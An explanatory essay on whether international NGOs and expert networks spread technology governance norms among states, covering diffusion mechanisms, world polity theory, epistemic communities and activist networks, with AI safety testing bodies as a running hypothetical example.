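# Do international NGOs and expert networks spread technology governance norms among states?

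## What norm diffusion means and how it can be shown

Norm diffusion is the spread of shared expectations about proper conduct from one state to another. Women's suffrage, a standard example, began as a demand in a few countries, and most governments now treat it as a normal feature of any state. Scholars have studied the spread of central banks, election observers and investment treaties, among other things, in the same way. Technology governance, meaning the rules and bodies governments use to steer a technology, may also spread like this, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case to study. Sociologists of the "world polity" school hold that voluntary organizations and experts spread models of the proper state around the world. Their critics give more weight to powerful states, markets, or governments facing the same problem at the same time.

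The claims that a norm spread, that campaigners or experts caused it to spread, and that it changed what states do each need separate evidence, though people in this debate often don't distinguish them. For example, a hundred governments may endorse a rule that no campaigner urged them to adopt, and governments may sign on to a rule because of a campaign without changing what they do.

### Norms and the groups that promote them

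The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, gives the standard definition of a norm: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." It also warns that people in policy debates often use the word for instruments that are not norms. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, emphasize a norm's "oughtness." Breaking a norm draws disapproval, while following it draws praise or, once people take the norm for granted, no reaction.

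Researchers can detect a norm without looking at compliance by checking whether states justify breaking it. When the United States kept its landmines in South Korea, its officials explained why they had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the officials would have had nothing to explain if there were no norm against mines. They measure the norm separately from conduct because a researcher who infers a norm from conduct cannot then use the norm to explain that conduct.

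Besides states, three kinds of group matter here. An international non-governmental organization (INGO), such as Amnesty International, is a voluntary organization that has members or works in several countries and was not founded by a treaty between governments. An intergovernmental organization (IGO), such as UNESCO or the OECD, has states as its members. Expert networks are more loosely organized. The most strictly defined kind is the epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on experts and policy, defines this as a group of professionals with recognized competence who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Belonging to the same profession is not enough, since economists, for example, share standards of evidence but often disagree about policy.

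An AI safety norm is an expectation that someone test, restrain or oversee advanced AI to prevent severe harm. Three such norms apply to companies developing AI, which are expected to evaluate models for dangerous abilities before release, publish a safety framework (a document setting out which abilities would trigger which precautions), and report serious incidents to an authority. A fourth applies directly to states, which are expected to run their own testing bodies, often called "AI safety institutes." The first three become norms for states when governments expect one another to require them of companies. A company publishing a framework voluntarily is therefore not evidence that the norm has spread among states.

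### Five levels of uptake

States can take up a norm to very different depths. Take evaluation before release:

- **Wording.** A minister's speech or a national strategy endorses testing.
- **Signature.** The government signs an international declaration or treaty that calls for it.
- **Institution.** The government founds and pays for a body that can test models.
- **Law.** The legislature obliges developers to have their models tested.
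- **Enforcement.** A regulator fines a company that skipped the test, or blocks the release.

The order runs roughly from least to most demanding, though a state can skip steps. It can hire testers, for example, without having signed anything. A count at one level is therefore a poor guide to the next. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field by Gilardi (2012), cites work on labor rights by Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash. Countries tended to strengthen labor rights when they traded heavily with partners that already protected those rights well, but the effect was stronger for laws than for practice. A study that looked only at laws would have overstated how much workers' lives changed. Sociologists call such a gap between formal policy and conduct "decoupling."

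### Why similar policies do not prove diffusion

In 1889 Francis Galton heard a paper comparing marriage laws across many societies and objected that some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them copies rather than independent cases. The difficulty of ruling out copying is still called Galton's problem. Researchers who study diffusion must instead show that copying took place. Similarity alone is not enough to do either.

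In *Introduction*, which opened a set of studies on the spread of liberal policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. A broader definition also includes promotion by a common source, such as an INGO that lobbies fifty governments at once, and it is the one required for claims that INGOs and experts spread norms. Under either definition, diffusion is a process, while convergence is the outcome of policies becoming more alike, which can happen without diffusion.

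Diffusion and independent decisions are hard to tell apart in the record of the late twentieth century. Simmons and colleagues report that the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent between 1980 and 2000. Democracy, privatization and open capital markets all followed the S-shaped curve that scholars associate with diffusion, in which a few countries adopt hesitantly, many others follow quickly, and adoption then levels off. But other scholars had explained economic opening by falling transport and communication costs, which made staying closed costlier for every government at once. On that account, governments could have opened their economies without looking at one another. Simmons and colleagues therefore take independent decisions as the null hypothesis, which they keep unless the evidence contradicts it.

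A norm can also spread widely and still leave governments with quite different policies. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* points out that governments often translate, reinterpret or resist the norms that reach them.

### Four mechanisms and a common shock

Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, sorted the theories of how policies spread into four families.

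*Coercion* means that a powerful state or organization changes a weaker government's incentives. For example, the European Union makes membership conditional on reform. Gilardi reports Mattli and Plümper's estimate that the prospect of joining explained about 40 percent of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. Simmons and colleagues add that strong states can work through NGOs they influence or through a monopoly on expertise, so an NGO's involvement may be evidence of a strong state's power.

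*Competition* means that governments match their economic rivals. In Gilardi's example, a country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign an investment treaty when other countries selling coffee to Europe have signed one, but not when countries selling steel to North America have. Competition can also raise standards, as when carmakers had to meet California's emission rules to sell cars there.

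*Learning* means that governments use other countries' experience to estimate what a policy will do. Italy's smoking ban went more smoothly than expected, and this became an argument for a ban in Switzerland. Governments can also misread that experience. After Chile privatized its pensions in 1981, its neighbors credited the reform with a jump in savings that turned out to have mainly other causes.

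*Emulation* means that a government adopts a policy because it seems proper, regardless of what is known about its effects. Dobbin and colleagues call theories of emulation "social construction," and proponents of these theories trace norms to expert communities and international organizations. Most claims about INGOs and experts rest on emulation, though experts can also contribute to learning by giving governments evidence of a policy's results.

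The alternative to all four is that governments respond independently to a *common shock*, an event that reaches many of them at once.

Scholars disagree about which mechanism best explains diffusion. In the concluding chapter to a volume of case studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, but thought governments lack the information that textbook rational learning requires. Gilardi sees more support for learning, since several studies find that governments are more likely to adopt what seems to have succeeded elsewhere. The disagreement is partly due to how the mechanisms are measured. Many researchers have measured emulation by the number of countries that have already adopted a policy. Brooks used a very similar figure, the share of adopters in the region, to measure learning, and Basinger and Hallerberg used the average tax rate abroad to measure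 competition. A researcher who finds that such a number affects policy has good evidence of interdependence but very little evidence of which mechanism caused it.

### An invented case: thirty testing bodies

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an AI model that unexpectedly finds serious flaws in widely used software. Sixty governments have the means to set up a body to test such models, and thirty do so within two years. The cumulative total, plotted by month, forms an S-curve.

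The curve settles nothing. Suppose all thirty governments decided in the week after the release, without a glance at one another, and then needed anything from six to twenty-four months to pass a budget and hire staff, most of them about fifteen. The openings would trace the same S. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence like this:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
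|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A loan or security pact made a testing body a condition, and officials had resisted until then | Governments under no outside pressure moved just as readily |
| Competition | Governments followed their rivals for AI investment or export markets, near or far | States with no such business to lose moved just as fast |
| Learning | Foundings picked up after an early body caught a dangerous fault, and slowed after another failed | Most governments acted before any body had tested a model |
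| Emulation | States with no AI industry joined in, officials spoke of what a responsible state has, and bad results elsewhere deterred nobody | Governments waited for proof, or built only what they had a use for |
| Common shock | Exposure to the software flaws predicts who acted and when, and ties to earlier founders add nothing | Equally exposed governments without such ties did nothing |

Real evidence is seldom this clear. Shared text is especially easy to over-read, because it can prove that a state copied a law without showing why. Gilardi retells a case from Sharman's work on tax blacklists, the lists of countries that a government treats as tax havens. Venezuela copied Mexico's law so literally that its own law referred to the Mexican constitution, and because Mexico's list had included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. The mistake suggests that Venezuelan officials had not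 thought hard about the consequences, which fits emulation better than learning, but a hurried official who believed that the Mexican law worked might have done the same.

Change over time can help show whether a norm is spreading. If governments increasingly adopt a policy because it is the proper thing to have, its results abroad should matter less to their decisions. Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet tested this on health-care reforms in OECD countries and found that results mattered more as time went on.

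More than one of the five explanations can apply to the same case. In the invented case, the shock might explain why thirty governments acted at all, and emulation might explain why they founded testing bodies instead of, say, making developers liable for damage. Haas similarly expects officials to consult experts most when a crisis has upset the officials' own understanding of a problem.

### What would have happened without the network

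The invented case now also includes an expert network, which has members in half of the sixty countries and has urged the creation of testing bodies for years. Of the thirty governments it could reach, twenty-one founded a testing body, compared with nine of the other thirty.

The network may have caused none of that large difference. Suppose 24 of the network's countries have an AI industry, compared with 6 of the others. Among countries with an industry, five in six founded a body, both inside the network (20 of 24) and outside it (5 of 6). Among countries without one, one in six did, again both inside (1 of 6) and outside (4 of 24). In this example the network had no effect, and the difference arose because its members were more likely to have an AI industry. The comparison can also understate the network's effect, for example if a government outside the network copied a neighbor that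 the network had persuaded.

The underlying difficulty is that nobody can observe what the same governments would have done without the network. Haas describes his method for approximating this as "straightforward but painstaking." The researcher establishes who belonged to the community and what they believed, ideally from what they published before the decision. The researcher then traces the members' contacts with officials, finds the credible alternatives that were ruled out because of the members' influence, and tests other explanations for what the officials did. Haas also recommends comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the periods before, during and after its activity.

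For the thirty testing bodies, the strongest evidence of diffusion would be a government that dropped a different plan after a briefing from the network and adopted a design the network had published before the startling model came out. An equally exposed country that the network failed to reach only because a grant ran out would be nearly as useful, for comparison. Testimony is less helpful because campaigners have reason to claim credit that ministers have reason to deny them.

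A network that "made the difference" may have caused a policy that would not otherwise have existed, brought it forward by some years, or shaped its details. Shaping details is the easiest of these to show and the least impressive. Summing up work on postwar economic planning and earlier studies, Haas himself concludes that expert networks influence the form of policy choices, but that how far states follow these networks still depends strongly on the distribution of power.

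Some norms may need no promoter once a few states have adopted them. By 2006 international observers monitored over 80 percent of elections in countries that were not yet consolidated democracies. Kelley credits NGOs, the UN Secretary-General and figures such as Jimmy Carter with launching the practice. Hyde disagrees, arguing that leaders committed to democracy invited observers to prove their commitment, and that failing to invite them then became a sign that a government lacked it. The rise in monitoring is consistent with both accounts.

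### Kinds of evidence and their limits

Cross-national statistics cover the most states. Event-history analysis, for example, estimates which conditions make a state adopt a policy sooner. Such statistics can show that ties to INGOs are associated with earlier adoption after allowing for wealth or trade, but, as in the invented network, an unmeasured difference between countries can produce the same pattern. Archives and interviews can establish, one country at a time, who proposed what to whom and what the alternatives were. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complains that most research on epistemic communities looks at scientists and at single cases, and a single case cannot supply the comparison between countries that Haas asks for.

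Histories of campaigns, such as those against landmines, follow activists from the first demand to the treaty text and establish the order of events well. They lean toward successful campaigns, so failed ones deserve at least as much attention. Comparisons of national AI strategies can reveal phrases and priorities shared by dozens of governments, but only at the level of wording. Tracing AI safety experts into advisory posts and drafting rooms comes closest to answering the causal question, but access doesn't prove influence, and the important documents may stay closed for decades. Signatures, budgets, statutes and penalties show how deeply states adopted a norm, but not who brought about its adoption.

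## How world polity theory explains the spread of shared models

Theories of emulation do not explain where governments get their ideas about which policies are proper. The sociologist John Meyer and his collaborators have worked on this question since the 1970s. They began with education, where new states were building school systems much like those of old states despite very different needs. Their answer, world polity theory (also called world society theory), is that a worldwide culture defines what a state is and does, and that governments act on this definition.

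Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) give the fullest statement of world polity theory in *World Society and the Nation-State*. They argue that many features of modern states come from models that organizations and professions spread around the world, and that a country's own needs, traditions and balance of power explain much less than most scholars assume.

### A newly discovered island

If explorers found an unknown society on an unknown island, Meyer and colleagues expect that it would soon form a government with the usual ministries, gain recognition from other states, and join the United Nations. Statisticians would sort the islanders into standard census categories. Economists could begin proposing policies from a few standard tables, without visiting. The islanders would become citizens with familiar rights, and outsiders would soon discover and condemn discrimination against women.

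People probably wouldn't debate whether the islanders had souls, as Europeans once did about the peoples of the Americas. Empires probably wouldn't race to colonize the island, and few people would say that its children needed no schooling beyond a little vocational training. Anyone could make these forecasts without knowing the island's history or culture, so if such forecasts tend to come true, the causes must lie mostly outside the island.

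The example illustrates the theory but can't support it, because the authors decide what happens on the island. Events went differently on North Sentinel Island, which belongs to India. Its people drive visitors away, and since the 1990s the Indian government has mostly kept outsiders from landing. The government hasn't built schools or a local administration there, although its census takers have tried to count the inhabitants from a distance. A world polity theorist could reply that protecting isolated peoples has become a world model too. That may be right, but someone relying only on the 1997 article would have predicted that India would build schools there.

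The main evidence for the theory is the record of new states. More than 130 had formed since 1945 when Meyer and colleagues wrote, and they consistently declared that they conformed to the standard model. When the Soviet Union broke up, even republics that were unprepared for independence became sovereign states rather than dependent territories.

### From world models to ministries

World polity theory starts from the claim that world models exist, in the sense that anyone can look them up. They are written down in census manuals, UN application forms, economics textbooks and professional standards.

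These models define what a state is. Meyer and colleagues ask where people got the idea of an actor with a bounded territory, a counted population, sovereign authority and a set of goals, whereas most theories of international politics take states and their interests as given and explain how states pursue them. Nearly all states say they share the same goals of economic growth and rights and opportunities for individuals. A government that said it existed to serve a dynasty or enlarge an empire would arouse suspicion, and ministries of war have become ministries of defense.

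Governments then enact the models to count as proper states. Meyer and colleagues write that officials are "enactors of scripts rather more than they are self-directed actors." A government that claims to be a modern state finds it hard to refuse the policies that go with that identity, because its opponents can quote its declared principles and call on groups abroad for support. A government that lacks money or skill can get help. International organizations urged countries to adopt population control, arguing that it served national development. UNESCO had little success promoting science policy until experts linked science to national development too.

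States sometimes enact a model by adopting the categories used in international statistics. In the 1950s UNESCO's statisticians needed comparable enrollment figures, so they reported them for six years of primary school followed by two three-year stages of secondary school. Meyer and colleagues say that many countries later arranged their schools in this pattern, generally without checking whether it suited them. But the pattern was older than UNESCO's tables. China had adopted it from the United States in 1922, and Japan did so in 1947 under American occupation. Some of the later adopters may also have been following a powerful state.

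The result is *isomorphism*, in which states become more alike in form even though their circumstances differ. One of the main examples is women's enrollment in universities, which grew rapidly everywhere at about the same time. Meyer and colleagues say this can only make sense if common world forces are at work. If economic need drove enrollment, it should have grown much more in developed economies than elsewhere. If it depended on a country's place in the world economy, it should have grown more in the dominant countries than in the periphery, and if it depended on local culture, it should have grown in Western but not Islamic countries.

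The finding counts against the simple versions of those three explanations, but a common world force need not be a cultural model. A common shock, such as falling birth rates or the growth of secondary schooling, could have sent more women to university in many countries at once. Meyer's school could answer that mass secondary schooling was itself a world model, and the dispute would then be about why secondary schooling spread.

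*Decoupling* follows from the same process. A government that copies a model from outside can create an education ministry much more easily than it can build schools. If creating a ministry is too difficult, officials may settle for a national plan, and if planning fails too, they can put the principle in the constitution. Meyer and colleagues say that the constitutions of poor countries are especially likely to promise welfare and progress that the state can't deliver. On the island, repeated failure would make people cynical, but in practice it would mainly lead to more planning and reform. The theory therefore predicts that many states will adopt the wording of world norms and far fewer will enforce them, with the widest gaps where states have the least capacity.

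States also expand, a process that Meyer and colleagues call "expansive structuration." Because the models come from outside, governments build more than local conditions call for. Poor countries set up universities whose graduates are overqualified for the available jobs and national airlines that need heavy subsidies. New agencies then create their own supporters. An environmental protection agency, for example, brings work to engineering firms and gives activists an office to lobby. Meyer and colleagues therefore reject the common view that globalization weakens states. They think a modern state may have less autonomy than before, but it has more to do and is usually better able to do it.

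### Why the absence of a world state helps

Meyer and colleagues think that world culture depends heavily on the absence of a world government that could impose shared models. They compare the world to the United States of the 1830s as Alexis de Tocqueville described it, a society with hardly any central state, organized in large part through voluntary associations and shared beliefs.

According to world polity theory, a world government could settle disputes by command and silence professions whose advice it disliked. Without one, people who want to change what states do have to persuade them, and an argument meant to persuade every state has to be in general terms, such as health, rights, science or progress. This gives advisers many opportunities to influence states. Meyer and colleagues call these advisers "rationalized others," meaning the sciences, professions and associations that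 tell states what their true responsibilities are. Their authority often exceeds their power and resources.

The lack of a central authority also means nobody can resolve the contradictions in world culture, such as the one between economic growth and environmental protection. Each side of a contradiction can support new demands and new organizations. *World Society and the Nation-State* therefore treats both the lack of a central authority and these contradictions as sources of expansion, conflict and change.

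The effect of having no world government is the hardest part of the theory to test, because no period with one exists for comparison. States are also unequal even without a world government. A few can attach conditions to loans or market access, so much of what looks like persuasion may have involved pressure.

### INGOs as carriers of world culture

In *World Culture in the World Polity* (1997), John Boli and George Thomas, two of Meyer's co-authors, examined the organizations that spread these models. They used data on almost 6,000 INGOs founded between 1875 and 1988 and catalogued by the Union of International Associations, which publishes a yearbook of such organizations from Brussels.

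Boli and Thomas found the same five principles across very different INGOs. *Universalism* is the belief that people everywhere have similar needs and that the organization's aims are valid for all of them. *Individualism* shows in membership, which is held by individuals or associations of individuals rather than clans or families. *Rational voluntaristic authority* means that decisions carry weight because people who joined freely make them through reasoned discussion and fair procedures. *Rationalized progress* is the belief that knowledge and method can improve the world. *World citizenship* means that everyone has rights and duties toward humanity as a whole, even though no world state grants or enforces them.

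INGOs can't tax, pass laws or send troops, but Boli and Thomas argue that they can still influence governments by lobbying, criticizing and convincing them. Much of their authority comes from the claim to want nothing for themselves. A health ministry may distrust advice from a rival government but find the same advice easier to accept from an association of physicians that speaks for medicine. Meyer and colleagues write, with some irony, that international organizations "often posture as objective disinterested others." The theory requires only that governments accept the claim, whether or not it is true.

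Technical and scientific bodies fit this account best. *Constructing world culture* (Boli and Thomas, 1999) covers them alongside the Red Cross, the women's movement, development organizations and the promoters of Esperanto. Engineers who propose a common screw thread can say that it will benefit everyone, and a government that adopts it doesn't feel that it has given in to anybody. Even so, a firm whose design becomes the standard saves money that its competitors have to spend. Human rights and environmental groups fit the account in another way, because they come closest to treating humanity as one community. But they often accuse governments of wrongdoing, which gives those governments a motive to deny that the groups are disinterested.

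Agreement with world culture is evidently not enough for a model to spread. Esperanto's supporters shared that culture's universalism and ideal of world citizenship, and they organized internationally, yet no state has made Esperanto its official language.

It is also unclear how much of this spread INGOs cause. The book's chapters, including *The Rationalization and Organization of Nature in the World Culture* by David Frank and colleagues, argue that the growth of INGOs since 1875 both reflects world culture and helps to spread it. If INGOs mostly reflect it, governments would have adopted much the same policies without them. Longhofer and Schofer found in 2010 that environmental NGOs multiplied only after states began to regulate the environment. Those were largely domestic groups, but the result suggests that NGOs and policy can be associated because the policy produced the NGOs.

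The data have weaknesses too. The Union compiled its figures for the nineteenth century retrospectively, and its categories grew out of its cooperation with the League of Nations and later the UN. New organizations enter the records late, so the most recent years in any series are hard to interpret. The overall growth is too large for these problems to explain, but the counts for particular types of organization are less certain.

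By 2019 the Union listed more than 75,000 INGOs, active and dormant, and more than 5,000 NGOs held consultative status at the UN. Some of this growth, especially among domestic NGOs, comes from donors' funding rules. Many donors fund only organizations with NGO status, so religious missions and village groups have registered as NGOs to qualify, which partly explains why they now look more alike.

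### World polity and world society

Intergovernmental organizations also multiplied. The sociologist Beckfield describes the growth in their number and in states' memberships in them over the last century as exponential. Scholars of Meyer's school often treat these organizations and INGOs as parts of a single system.

Cole (2017), in *World polity or world society?*, objects that the school uses the two terms interchangeably. He proposes "world polity" for the state-centered side of the global system, which would include UNESCO and treaties between governments, and "world society" for the civil society side, which would include Amnesty International or an association of chemists. Most writers still use "world polity" for both.

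The distinction matters for any claim about NGOs. Suppose governments that belong to many intergovernmental organizations adopt a policy early, while their citizens' memberships in INGOs make no difference. Meyer and colleagues would still be right that world models spread. But the models would have spread through organizations that governments created and pay for, with little help from activists and voluntary associations.

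### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

It is hard to think of anything a government might do that would count against world polity theory. A state that adopts a world model confirms the theory whether it follows the model or ignores it, because the theory predicts decoupling of policy from practice. Meyer and colleagues treat open resistance similarly, arguing that religious fundamentalists who reject modern culture still want nation-building, mass schooling and organized health care, and so mostly add to isomorphism. Even torture and corruption count as evidence for world culture, since people once treated them as routine or local matters and now treat them as global problems.

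This objection holds against the theory as a general picture of the world, but some of its narrower claims could turn out false. If only countries with many researchers founded science ministries, for instance, the theory would be wrong about science ministries. The theory also implies that states founded in the same decade should resemble one another more than their wealth or region would suggest, and that gaps between policy and practice should be widest where a poor state has borrowed a model from outside. If the rich states that wrote the model broke it just as often, weak capacity couldn't explain the gaps. Statistical studies have tested claims of this kind, including whether states with more ties to INGOs adopt policies sooner.

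Defenders of the theory also say that its early forecasts, such as the continued spread of mass schooling, came true. That is weak support, because an economist who thought schooling raises productivity would have made the same forecast.

A better reply is to predict what kind of decoupling will occur. In a study of how places become World Heritage Sites, Elliott and Schmutz separate gaps caused by a lack of technical capacity from gaps caused by a mismatch between an abstract world principle and a local culture. Over time, money and training should close the first kind of gap but not the second. Neither category covers a government that signs a promise to quiet its critics and never intends to keep it. That may be the most important case for the governance of a risky technology, and the theory does not distinguish it well from a sincere attempt that fails.

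### Whether the universal principles are Western

Critics point out that the supposedly universal principles closely resemble those of Western liberalism. Meyer and colleagues agree that the principles are Western in origin. They describe modern rationalized culture as a highly successful form of the West's earlier religious system, with scientists and professionals in place of the clergy and salvation sought through well-designed institutions. They call the principles "universal" because they are presented as applying to everyone, regardless of where they originated.

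That answers the charge of naivety, but not the worry about influence. The United States was a principal designer of the international institutions founded after 1945, and many countries also used it as a model. INGO headquarters are concentrated in a few countries. A small part of the world can therefore decide what a universally worded principle requires.

Newer research challenges the idea that shared models all spread from the West. Hedin's study of Cold War documents from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, suggests that the ILO took ideas for protecting workers almost wholesale from communist Yugoslavia and hid their origin by presenting them as universal. This is a single case, and it also shows how easily one country's preferences can be presented as universal.

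Another reply draws on Roland Robertson, a sociologist who studied how global and local cultures mix. People now tend to defend local practices in universal terms. For example, a Muslim student who insists on wearing a hijab at a Western university can appeal to religious freedom as a human right. On this view, world culture leaves room for difference but limits how people can argue for it.

### Power and choice

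Realists, who explain international politics by the interests and strength of states, think world polity theory leaves out power. Meyer and colleagues reply that realism explains domination well but does not easily explain why even weak states are formally equal, keep their sovereignty and continue to expand. They think external support for a state's legitimate purposes explains more of this than imposition by dominant countries does.

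Supporting an NGO can also be a way to impose a model on it, though. Sové Lavi, a health NGO in Haiti, ran a program that promoted condoms. Under George W. Bush, the American aid agency USAID pressed it to promote sexual abstinence instead. A count of NGOs and their programs would include Sové Lavi as a voluntary organization spreading advice on HIV, but would miss the donor's role in changing that advice. The case fits Simmons and colleagues' warning that strong states can work through NGOs. World polity theory is also weak at explaining why one model prevails over another, since condom promotion and abstinence both had advocates who claimed to speak for public health.

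Critics say the theory neglects agency because its governments seem to do nothing except follow scripts. Meyer and colleagues admit that they simplified on purpose, and that states, organizations and individuals also shape world culture. Later writers have tried to account for the choices governments make. Alasuutari and Qadir describe "domestication," in which politicians use comparisons with other countries to argue their side in domestic disputes and then treat the outcome as a national policy. The foreign model matters in this account, but local politicians decide when to bring it up and how to use it.

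Writing with Pope about corporate social responsibility, Meyer himself now describes diffusion as typically partial, decoupled, adapted to local contexts and dependent on how well a model fits existing structures. This is more realistic than uniform copying, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a model that arrives late, incomplete and heavily altered would still count as having spread.

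### Restrictions on NGOs and illiberal models

In 1997 Meyer and colleagues expected the authority of world models to last. But they thought it might decline if the world stayed calm, because they suspected that the Cold War had led both sides to promote human development worldwide.

Instead, NGOs faced a backlash. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries passed laws between 1993 and 2012 restricting foreign funding for NGOs working on their territory. Countries as different as Azerbaijan, Equatorial Guinea and Vietnam have introduced new restrictions. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary accused NGOs of being part of a Western effort to undermine national sovereignty. In the United States, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, came under pressure to register as a foreign agent.

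Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer, who belong to Meyer's school, argue in *Contentions over World Culture* (2020) that NGOs depend on a liberal culture in which private people may organize for public purposes. When that culture loses authority, governments can more easily describe NGOs as foreign interference. If NGOs simply met local needs, a change in the ideological climate abroad shouldn't affect them much, and hard times might even produce more of them. Dupuy and colleagues give more weight to rulers' fear of losing office, since foreign money may reach their opponents. The explanations are compatible, because rulers who fear losing office still need a justification that others will accept, and they can find one more easily in an illiberal climate.

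The new work changes the theory by tying the history of world culture to power. Liberal models gained authority after 1945, when the United States helped design the main international institutions, and gained more after the collapse of Soviet communism removed their chief rival. They could lose that authority if the states behind them lost influence or interest. In 2025 the United States, for decades the largest aid donor, shut down USAID, which had funded many NGOs.

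It also raises the possibility that illiberal models spread in the same way. In 2012 Russia passed a "foreign agents" law that made many groups with foreign funding register with the state, and Hungary and Georgia passed similar laws in 2017 and 2024. The similarity doesn't prove copying. But if these governments did copy, states can become more alike by adopting a norm against INGOs, which INGOs themselves could hardly have spread. The governments could even defend such laws by appealing to national sovereignty, a central principle of world culture.

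Around 2019, world polity scholars thought that illiberal movements were still too scattered to offer a coherent alternative, and they expected NGOs to keep growing, though probably more slowly. The revised theory implies that the spread of norms depends as much on how governments view outside organizations as on how many there are. An INGO that one government welcomes as a neutral adviser may be unable to open an office in a neighboring country.

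## Other theories of expert, activist and state influence

World polity theory explains why a government might find a policy appropriate. It is less useful for explaining who brought the policy to the government's attention, or why one campaign succeeds and a similar one fails. Three theories from political science treat experts and activists as more deliberate actors, who look for openings, choose whom to press, and often lose. Realists doubt that this effort matters much unless powerful states want the same thing.

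### Experts who advise uncertain governments

Haas begins with governments that don't know what is in their interest. A government may want cheap food and clean rivers but not know whether a new pesticide threatens either. It doesn't know how the pesticide moves through soil and water or what a ban would do, and it can't learn this from raw data or from guesses about what other states intend. Someone has to interpret the evidence, and whoever does can influence what officials believe their country's interests are.

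One kind of group that can do this is the epistemic community, whose members must share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Keynesians may qualify, although economists as a whole do not. Interest groups share aims without agreeing on causes. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermines their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would go on lobbying. He cites C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but refused to oppose it publicly on medical grounds, as an example of professional standards holding under pressure. Researchers rarely see a whole community face that test, so they have to judge from what members published and how they argued.

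Experts usually begin to gain influence during a crisis, when standard procedures may stop working and leaders may not even know which policy would help them stay in power. Experts can tell them what caused the crisis, what each option would probably do, and who would gain or lose. They can also rule options out, which may matter more than recommending one.

Experts gain more lasting influence by taking posts in government than by advising ministers, who can stop listening. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Haas expects a group that holds such posts to keep its influence until another crisis discredits its advice. Its ideas can also reach other countries through conferences, journals and joint research, or through officials who press their foreign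 counterparts to act.

The number of government posts grew quickly after the Second World War. Haas reports that the average country had about 12 ministries in 1950 and nearly 18 in 1975, and that 118 countries set up environmental agencies between 1972 and 1982. Meyer's school would count these agencies as evidence of isomorphism, the tendency of states to adopt similar structures. Both interpretations can be right, since a ministry founded for show still needs staff, and the staff may take its purpose seriously.

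Haas sees limits to experts' influence. Leaders may ask for advice to justify a decision they have already made, to delay one, or to have somebody to blame. When experts disagree, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Agreement among experts can even end cooperation. International commodity agreements were meant to steady the prices of raw materials, but experts came to agree that cooperating would bring no joint gain, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed.

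Experts can also lose to activists. Whale biologists, industry managers and environmentalists competed to shape the rules on whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had not recommended a blanket ban.

### Activists who go around their own government

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) explains how people with little power at home can still influence their government. In their "boomerang" pattern, as summarized in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, local activists blocked by their own government ask INGOs for help. The INGOs win over foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on the activists' government.

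In the 1980s rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon, led by Chico Mendes, were losing their forest to cattle ranchers and got little help from the authorities. They allied with environmental groups in the United States, which lobbied Congress and the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank was financing a road into the region, and in 1987 it suspended payments. Brazil later created reserves where tappers could keep working the forest.

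Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics, and the tappers' campaign used at least three. *Information politics* means getting credible facts quickly to people who can act on them, as the campaign did when it brought testimony from the forest to legislators in Washington. *Symbolic politics* uses an event or a person to make a distant problem understandable, as Mendes's murder in 1988 did. *Leverage politics* enlists a more powerful actor, in this case the bank. *Accountability politics* holds a government to its own promises. After Moscow signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which included commitments on human rights, Soviet dissidents did this by forming a group to record violations.

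The boomerang works only if the target state is vulnerable to outside pressure. Murdie (2009), in *Signals Without Borders*, looks for this vulnerability in a state's dependence on aid and trade and in how democratic it is. A rich autocracy that needs no loans can ignore much criticism. This implies that campaigners should have more success with weak states than with strong ones, unless they can persuade the strong ones directly.

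What activists campaign about also matters. Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns work best across cultures when they concern unequal legal opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially harm with a short chain from cause to injury. Finnemore and Sikkink think this explains why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while many of the same people failed with temperance. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, isn't convinced, because he thinks those weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal. If Keck and Sikkink are right, though, it is hard to campaign about a technology that might cause a disaster in ten years, because there are no victims to show people yet.

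*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" pattern, in which INGOs that are blocked at the international level start the campaign themselves and bring in local groups. A researcher who finds local groups demanding a norm therefore can't assume the demand began with those groups.

### What INGOs want for themselves

Early researchers saw INGOs as altruists who corrected the selfishness of states. Heiss and Johnson, in *Internal, Interactive, and Institutional Factors*, review later work that treats them as organizations that have staff to pay and face competitors. Some scholars compare them to firms. Clifford Bob describes local groups as struggling for attention and money in a "harsh, Darwinian marketplace," and other researchers have found that this competition can reward INGOs for exaggerating a crisis.

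Murdie cites an estimate that more aid to developing countries passes through NGOs than through the United Nations or the World Bank. In her own models, some INGOs may care about donations or private gain as well as their cause. Donors and governments can't observe an INGO's motives, so they have to infer them from its behavior. In some outcomes of the models, sincere groups act differently from self-interested ones and the audience can tell them apart, but in others both act alike and a sincere warning may be ignored.

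An interest in funding can affect which norms anyone campaigns for, though it doesn't make a campaign's claims false. The way an INGO makes decisions can also affect which norms are taken up. Wendy Wong, whose book Heiss and Johnson discuss, compared Amnesty International with six other human rights groups. She argues that an INGO does most to raise a right's political profile when a central office chooses what to campaign on and can veto local departures from that agenda, while local branches carry out the work.

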